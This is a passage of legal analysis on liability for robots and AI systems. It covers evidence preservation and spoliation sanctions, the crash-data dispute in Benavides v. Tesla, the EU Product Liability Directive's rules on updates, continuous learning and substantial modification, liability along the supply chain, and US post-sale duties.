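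Rule 37(e) covers electronic information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost. The judge can order measures to cure the other side's harm. The harshest measures, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost data were unfavourable, require proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Some courts used to allow that instruction for negligence alone. The committee that revised the rule rejected this approach, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2016) noted in a dispute between Chrysler and a dealership that had discarded old emails when it changed providers. The court sanctioned the dealership, but not in the way Chrysler had requested.

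Courts rarely impose the harshest penalty for destroying evidence, but they do impose it. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a dispute between two self-driving companies, WeRide and AllRide. AllRide had left an automatic deletion setting on, which destroyed emails from across the company. It disclosed this the night before a hearing on WeRide's demands for evidence. The judge entered default against AllRide and two individuals.

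A robot maker must preserve relevant logs once it should expect a lawsuit. Before then, deleting uneventful logs every six months carries little risk of sanctions under Rule 37(e). Once the police report that one of its robots has injured someone, the maker should stop deleting that robot's logs.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

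The parties fought for more than a year over what Tesla calls a snapshot, which contains the data needed to make a video of what the car detected and planned before a crash. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla produced camera footage and diagnostic logs but maintained that it had never received the full snapshot. It had searched its servers by two identifiers and found nothing under either.

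The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory in October 2024. Within minutes, he found the data Tesla had said it didn't have and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

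In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom refused the plaintiffs' request for a default judgment, or at least a ruling that Autopilot was defective. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but saw too little evidence that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. The plaintiffs also had everything they needed three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to reimburse the cost of recovering and analysing the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report that an Autopilot engineer had testified that someone at Tesla probably took "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database, so the plaintiffs' continued suspicion is understandable.

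Both sides used the recovered data at trial. The video showed that the car detected the SUV about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, those distances left 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer called the data "amazingly helpful", saying it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. Detection less than two seconds before impact doesn't establish that on its own, but an attentive driver could have noticed the end of the road before the car detected the SUV.

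Before trial, Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, according to Fortune (2025). The claims over design and warnings went to the jury, which in August 2025 found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds \$243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as \$19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and \$23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added \$200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, bringing the total to \$242.6 million.

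Nobody knows how much the missing data influenced the jury. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified only about its handling of the data, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had used this to suggest a cover-up. Tesla quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. According to Tesla, the judge had ruled the evidence irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt". If the jury did punish Tesla for the lost data, the consequence was far greater than the judge's sanction.

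Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July with three other business groups, argues that Florida law doesn't require safety features that ordinary buyers in 2019 would not have expected, and that the punitive damages are excessive. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned or, failing that, punitive damages capped at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's \$243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's \$42.6 million share is about \$128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

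In a separate Florida lawsuit over a fatal crash, a state judge did find wilful misconduct, ruling in October 2025 that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two discovery orders from 2023 (order quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025). *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that Tesla had handed over 123,000 pages of test material in July 2025, in a format the judge considered "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

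Under the EU directive, the *Benavides* plaintiffs might have obtained a presumption of defect without proving bad faith, because Tesla had the data and didn't disclose them. But Tesla could have tried to rebut the presumption, whereas the default judgment the plaintiffs sought would have ended the dispute over liability. It is also unclear from the directive whether the presumption would still have applied after the plaintiffs found the data themselves.

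### Whether firms will keep fewer records

Makers have a reason to be wary of good records, because a log can prove that a maker's robot failed and a test report can prove that the maker knew it might. If the claimant has the burden of proof, the maker could improve its chances in court by keeping fewer records and deleting them sooner.

Presumptions that favour claimants when logs are missing can change whether a maker saves money by not keeping them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maker faces 100 claims averaging €150,000, and that its robots were responsible in 40 of them. With full logs it pays those 40 claims, which total €6 million, plus €0.5 million for storage. Without logs the courts can't tell valid claims from invalid ones. If claimants then win 30% of the time, the maker pays €4.5 million, which is €2 million less than with logs. If presumptions raise the claimants' success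 rate to 60%, it pays €9 million, which is €2.5 million more than with logs. The maker breaks even at a success rate of about 43%.

A maker of dangerous robots may have a financial reason not to keep logs. If its robots were responsible in 80 of the 100 claims, full logs would cost it €12.5 million, while having none would cost €9 million. Witnesses and restaged crossings would probably raise the claimants' success rate against such a maker, but perhaps not enough to make keeping logs the less expensive choice. Presumptions therefore encourage record-keeping mainly among makers whose records would clear them. To get logs from the others, the law has to require them and make their absence expensive, which the presumption for a missing logger helps to do.

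A maker might also review every accident within a week, save the logs that clear the robot and let the rest expire. The directive makes this risky while the logs exist, because the maker must disclose the harmful ones too. After six months the risk falls sharply, unless national law penalises the deletion. A court that sees complete logs for every case the maker won, and none for the others, should infer that the missing logs would have hurt the maker.

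Logs are also useful outside court. A maker that can't reconstruct its accidents can't easily fix their causes, so it will face more claims later. Tesla's lawyer told the *Benavides* jury that the company was glad to have the snapshot after all. A defence lawyer could be expected to say this, but the data did support part of Tesla's defence, and if the company had had it from the start, it would have avoided the accusation of a cover-up.

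Firms may respond by restricting access to their data instead of keeping less of it. The hacker in the *Benavides* case told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its control over crash data, and that he couldn't extract the snapshot after a similar accident today. Firms can have good security reasons to encrypt data, and a court can still order them to decrypt it. But the plaintiffs discovered Tesla's mistake only because they could read a copy that Tesla didn't control. If only the maker can read a robot's memory, a claimant can't use such a copy to check the maker's statement that the data don't exist.

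## Changing data, updates and several suppliers after sale

After an accident, a robot may contain different software from what its maker sold. Product liability law developed around goods that leave the factory finished. If a kettle's handle breaks after four years, the court asks whether the handle was already too weak when the kettle was sold. The 1985 directive let a maker avoid liability by proving that the defect had probably arisen later, and the new Product Liability Directive keeps this defence in Article 11(1)(c).

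The defence fits machine learning badly. A robot's surroundings can change after sale, for example when a city fills with electric scooters that were not in the detector's training data. The maker can also replace the model, or the model may keep learning by itself. If liability depended only on the robot's condition at sale, a maker could sell a safe robot, make it dangerous a month later with an update, and owe nothing to the people it injured.

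### The manufacturer's control

The new Directive therefore extends the manufacturer's responsibility for as long as it controls the product. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it is able to supply software updates, itself or through another firm. A manufacturer whose robots check for new software every night therefore controls them even in a year when it sends none.

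Under recital 18, a maker does not consent to an add-on merely by making the connection technically possible, recommending a brand or failing to forbid it. If a restaurant plugs another firm's night camera into a spare port on its robot, the camera is outside the robot maker's control unless the maker presents it as part of the robot.

Under Article 7, a court judging whether a product was safe enough must consider the moment the product left the maker's control, if that came after the sale. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, regards control as the crucial factor because a maker that still has access to the product can correct what the product has learned. He cites a view that the later date should apply only to software, and that hardware should be judged as it was at sale. This is sensible, since a nightly connection lets the maker repair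 a detector but not a worn brake.

Shutting down the update server could end a maker's responsibility for dangers that appear afterwards. But the public's expectations take account of a product's expected lifespan, so a robot that people expect to last eight years may be defective if its maker stops its security updates after three.

### Later defects and missing updates

Under Article 11(2), a maker can't use the later-defect defence if the defect comes from one of these sources and the source is within its control:

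- a related service, such as a live feed of traffic-light data that the robot needs to cross roads
- software, including updates
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety
- a substantial modification of the product

A maker can still use the defence for a brake that wore out. The maker can also use the state-of-knowledge defence, but recital 52 ties that defence to the whole period in which the maker controls the product, so discoveries made after the sale can defeat it.

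The Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates (recital 51), so a restaurant can't use it to demand a better detector. But if the lack of a safety update makes the robot defective and someone is hurt, the maker has to pay. Other EU laws, such as the one on medical devices, make manufacturers responsible for safety throughout a product's life.

Recital 51 mainly concerns security holes, which leaves some doubt about drift, because a detector that misses a new type of scooter has no security hole. But Article 11 is broader and covers any update "necessary to maintain safety", so the maker should be liable for drift too.

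The maker is not responsible for a missing update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. This rule helps the maker only if the danger arose after the sale. Suppose the robot could never detect people in snow, the maker later issued a winter update, and the restaurant ignored it. If the robot was already defective when the maker sold it, the restaurant's failure doesn't reduce what the maker owes an injured passer-by. That failure may also give the passer-by a negligence claim against the restaurant.

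### Whether the robot was always fragile

In version (b), the detector was trained on images of dry streets and was bad at detecting people in snow from the first day. The defect existed before the first snowfall revealed it, so the later-defect defence fails on the facts. It would also have failed under the 1985 directive.

In version (c), by contrast, the robot would have detected this woman on the day of sale. Under the 1985 directive, the maker could have argued that the defect arose only when it installed the retrained model. Article 11(2) removes that argument. The woman still has to prove that the new model is not safe enough.

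An expert can often tell the two kinds of case apart by running the stored camera image through both the original model and the one in use.

| Original model | Model in use at the accident | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misses her | Misses her | The robot was fragile from the start |
| Detects her | Misses her | The update created the weakness |
| Misses her | Detects her | The update fixed the detector, and something else failed |
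| Detects her | Detects her | The settings, brakes, planner or supervisor failed |

One image is weak evidence, because a tiny change in light might reverse either model's result. The expert should repeat the comparison on many restaged scenes. A scratched lens can also distort the comparison. If both models miss her in the stored image but detect her through a clean lens, the fault may be in the hardware, for which the maker still has the later-defect defence.

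In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that when users can't tell why an updated system gives a new answer to the same input, it is harder for them to judge when to rely on the system. In an injury claim, it may be enough to know that the answer changed. The reason matters more to a remote supervisor, who has learned from experience which scenes the robot handles badly and, after an update, may be watching for the wrong ones.

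### Products that keep learning

A product that learns after sale can change without an update. Under recital 40, this learning can amount to a substantial modification, and the law then treats the product as if it had reached the market again on the day of the change.

Under Article 4(18), a modification is substantial if it meets the test in product safety law, where that law has one. Otherwise, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing one or increase the risk.

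Suppose a delivery robot initially keeps one metre away from pedestrians. It learns that passing closer makes deliveries faster, and it reduces the distance by one centimetre a week. After a year it passes people at 48 centimetres. The total change looks substantial, although no single week's change does. The word "original" in Article 4(18) supports comparing the robot with its condition at sale rather than its condition a week earlier. Even then, there is no obvious date on which the modification happened.

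*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies the same problem in the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. The Guide's three-point test for software changes was designed for separate patches, but a learning system changes continuously.

Product safety laws also define substantial modification differently. Under the AI Act, a change is substantial if the initial conformity assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the Cyber Resilience Act's test as whether a change affects compliance with cybersecurity requirements or alters the purpose. The same update could be substantial under one law but not the other, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't specify which law's test applies. Article 96 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission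 to issue guidelines on substantial modification under that Act.

Makers can influence whether a change counts as substantial. The AI Act does not treat a learning system's changes as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A robot maker could write that the passing distance "may adapt between 40 and 100 centimetres". This would mainly prevent the ten-year expiry period from restarting. It wouldn't free the maker from liability for an injury, because the maker remains liable for software within its control.

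That can be a real loss for victims, because an ordinary update can make a robot dangerous when the ten years have almost run out. Izquierdo Grau considers the fixed period poorly suited to products that change, although he accepts that ten years may be long enough for technology that soon becomes obsolete. Legislators didn't adopt the European Law Institute's proposal to lift the limit for damage caused by machine learning unless the maker proved that the defect was there from the start.

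A substantial modification may also bring an older robot under the new Directive. A robot that entered service in November 2026 falls under the 1985 directive, but if its maker substantially modifies it in 2028, a claimant could argue that it is now a new product covered by the new Directive.

Izquierdo Grau would limit the Directive's rule on continuous learning to generative AI, but the rule should depend on whether a model changes after sale. Many generative models are frozen before release, while a pedestrian detector, which generates nothing, could keep learning in use.

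When a system keeps learning after sale, evidence about it also becomes harder to reuse. Ferrario and Hatherley note that copies of the same system can start to behave differently at different sites. A second victim may then be unable to rely on the first victim's tests.

### Liability along the supply chain

Suppose a model supplier sells a pedestrian detector to a robot maker. A delivery company buys the robots, fine-tunes the detector (trains it further on its own images) and sells the robots to a restaurant under its own brand. One of the robots injures a woman, whose losses come to €60,000.

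The robot maker is liable if the robot was defective, even if the defect came from a component within the maker's control. The model supplier is also liable if its detector was defective and made the robot defective. The supplier can avoid liability by proving that the robot's design or the maker's instructions caused the defect, for example because the maker ordered a detector for daylight and then sold the robot for night deliveries.

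The delivery company counts as a manufacturer because it presents itself as one by putting its name on the robot. It would be liable even if it had changed nothing else. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same rule to firms that sell AI agents under their own brands, and notes that the rule doesn't cover money an agent loses. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such losses themselves.

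If the delivery company had kept the maker's brand, its liability would depend on the fine-tuning. A firm becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. It can escape liability by proving that the defect concerns a part its change did not affect. If the maker had approved the fine-tuning, the change would be within the maker's control and the maker would be liable for it.

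The maker's responsibility for unapproved fine-tuning is less clear. The maker did not consent to the change but can still send updates, which is enough for control under the second half of the definition. A literal reading could make the maker responsible for changes it never allowed. The recital on consent suggests a narrower reading, under which the maker is responsible for its own software and for changes it accepted.

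The restaurant is not a manufacturer if it only uses the robot. Changing a setting within the range the maker offers should not make it one either, since the maker must have foreseen such changes. If the restaurant retrains the detector itself, it is unclear whether it becomes a manufacturer, because the Directive defines "putting into service" as the first use of a product not yet on the market, and the robot was already on the market. A court could still treat the modified robot as a new product and its next trip as a first use.

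If the robot maker is outside the EU, the woman can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative. A distributor becomes liable if no liable firm in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her asking.

### Fine-tuning a general-purpose model

The detector may itself be a fine-tuned version of a general-purpose model. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the AI Act doesn't specify who is responsible for such a model after another firm has modified it. Freshfields explains that under the Commission's guidelines, a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training the original took $3\times10^{24}$ calculations, the threshold is $10^{24}$.

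Computing power is a poor measure of danger. Training a detector on a few thousand badly chosen images could make it miss wheelchair users, while using only a tiny fraction of the guidelines' computing threshold. The guidelines determine duties under the AI Act, and a court should be reluctant to use them to decide who pays for an injury.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that a deployer of a high-risk system might steer it with written prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so that the deployer can argue it made no substantial modification. This argument should fail under the Directive's own test, which depends on how the change affects performance and risk, regardless of the technique used. It is more likely to succeed where product safety law supplies the test.

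### Joint liability, recourse and open-source software

Under Article 12, the woman can claim the full €60,000 from any firm that is liable for her injury. She doesn't have to work out each firm's share, and if one of them is bankrupt, the others bear that loss. Article 14 then allows the firm that pays to seek a contribution from the others, in line with national law. If the robot maker pays everything and a court attributes 70% of the responsibility to the model supplier, the maker can recover €42,000.

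The robot maker recovers nothing from the supplier if it has agreed to waive that right. Article 12 allows the waiver only if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market, which under the EU's definition means fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. The woman can still sue the supplier, because no contract can limit her claim.

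The waiver encourages small firms to write software for dangerous products, but it weakens their incentive to test that software. The robot maker therefore has more reason to do its own tests of the detector, and it is usually better placed to do them because it knows the cameras, the brakes and the streets.

A maker that uses free and open-source software may have nobody to recover its losses from, because the Directive exempts non-commercial developers. The exemption does not apply if the developer charges for the software, or supplies it in exchange for personal data and uses that data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. Putting software in a public repository is not commercial by itself. If a company gives away a model and earns money from related services, a court would have to decide whether the free release was part of that business.

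### Monitoring and version records

To use one of these defences, a firm has to prove the facts behind it, which takes records. It needs similar records to recover money from the other firms.

| Firm | What it may need to prove | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Its detector was sound, or the robot's design or the maker's instructions caused the defect | Every version delivered, test results, the maker's specification, disclosed limits |
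| Robot maker | The defect came from worn hardware or a change it did not authorise | Software and settings on each robot by date, camera checks, approvals given and refused |
| Firm that fine-tunes | The defect lies in a part it did not affect | The model as received, the added data, tests of both versions on the same images |
| Deployer | It took reasonable care | Installation dates, changes to settings, complaints, responses to alerts |

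Each firm should keep a working copy of every model it supplied or received, because a list of version numbers is not enough. It should also give the other firms a fingerprint of each model so that nobody can later substitute a different one.

Firms also need to monitor the product's surroundings. Ferrario and Hatherley describe software that compares recent inputs with the training data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. If scooters appeared in 0.1% of the training images and now appear in 6% of the robot's images, the alarm should sound. Fixed thresholds often work badly where conditions keep changing, so some systems adjust them automatically. But a threshold that follows recent data too closely could miss a slow drift.

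These alarms show that the street has changed, but they don't show whether the robot has started to miss people. The robot can't count the people it failed to detect, so the maker has to send a sample of images to human reviewers, preferably including stretches where the robot detected nobody.

Ferrario and Hatherley also propose rules for telling users about updates. In a simple example, they divide accuracy into levels, the top one starting at 90%. A detector that falls from 97% to 91% stays in the top level, even though its errors have tripled. They would require disclosure of changes like this if users need to know about them, but not of every minor update. A restaurant could then keep its robots indoors in snow, and a court could check what the restaurant had been told.

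AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* shows that the 2026 amendments also help firms that take over a high-risk system. The original provider must give the new provider technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. For delivery robots, comparable duties would have to come from the machinery rules.

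### When a supplier changes a model behind an interface

Some robot makers may never receive a copy of the model. Suppose the robot sends unclear images to a supplier's servers and gets back "person" or "no person". The supplier replaces the model one night without telling anyone, and the next day the robot hits a man whom the old model would have detected.

The man can probably claim compensation from both firms if the change made the robot defective. Software is a product even when it runs in the cloud, and the robot maker consented to its integration. The maker may reply that it agreed only to the version it had tested. That argument is stronger if the supplier agreed in the contract to provide a fixed version, but it is still unconvincing, because the maker chose to let a remote service control when the robot stops. The maker would do better to use the contract to seek reimbursement from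 the supplier.

Proof is the bigger problem, because the supplier may have the only copy of the old model, and a disclosure order does not help if the supplier has deleted it.

The maker can look for silent changes by sending the same test images every night. If a change affects 1% of scenes and the images are a random sample, 500 images will reveal it with a probability of

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx99.3\%.$$

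If the change affects only 0.1% of scenes, the chance of detecting it falls to about 39%, and the maker needs roughly 3,000 images to reach 95%. This assumes that an unchanged model always gives the same answer to the same image. Even a good test may find the change only after a day of deliveries, so the maker should also insist on advance notice, a fixed version and continued access to the old one. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, but it doesn't expressly require notice of every change.

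An update that improves one system can also cause harm by disrupting another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The supplier of the rating system makes it more accurate for elderly patients, which changes the pattern of ratings. The alarm system may then work worse, although nobody has changed it. If a patient dies, it is hard to call the improved rating system defective. The better claim may be against the maker of the alarm system, because the Directive requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of connected products, and that maker could have foreseen that the ratings would change.

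### Duties after sale in the United States

US courts generally judge a product's design and warnings as of the time of sale, and treat the seller's later conduct separately. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a seller must warn of a risk after the sale if a reasonable seller would. This depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify people who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them with a warning they can act on, and on whether the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. States differ in how far they accept this duty.

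A robot maker that has a list of its customers and connects to every machine each night would find it hard to claim that a warning was impractical. It can tell restaurants to keep the robots indoors when it snows, even though it can't warn every pedestrian.

The duty to recall a product is much narrower. Under the *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to recall only if the government has ordered a recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. A maker that discovers the snow problem after selling a robot may therefore have to warn its customers without having to fix the detector. If the robot was defective at sale, the victim can still sue over the original design.

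If an update created the danger, as in version (c), a US claimant could argue that the maker was negligent in releasing it. She could also argue that the update was a defective product, but it is unsettled whether software counts as a product.
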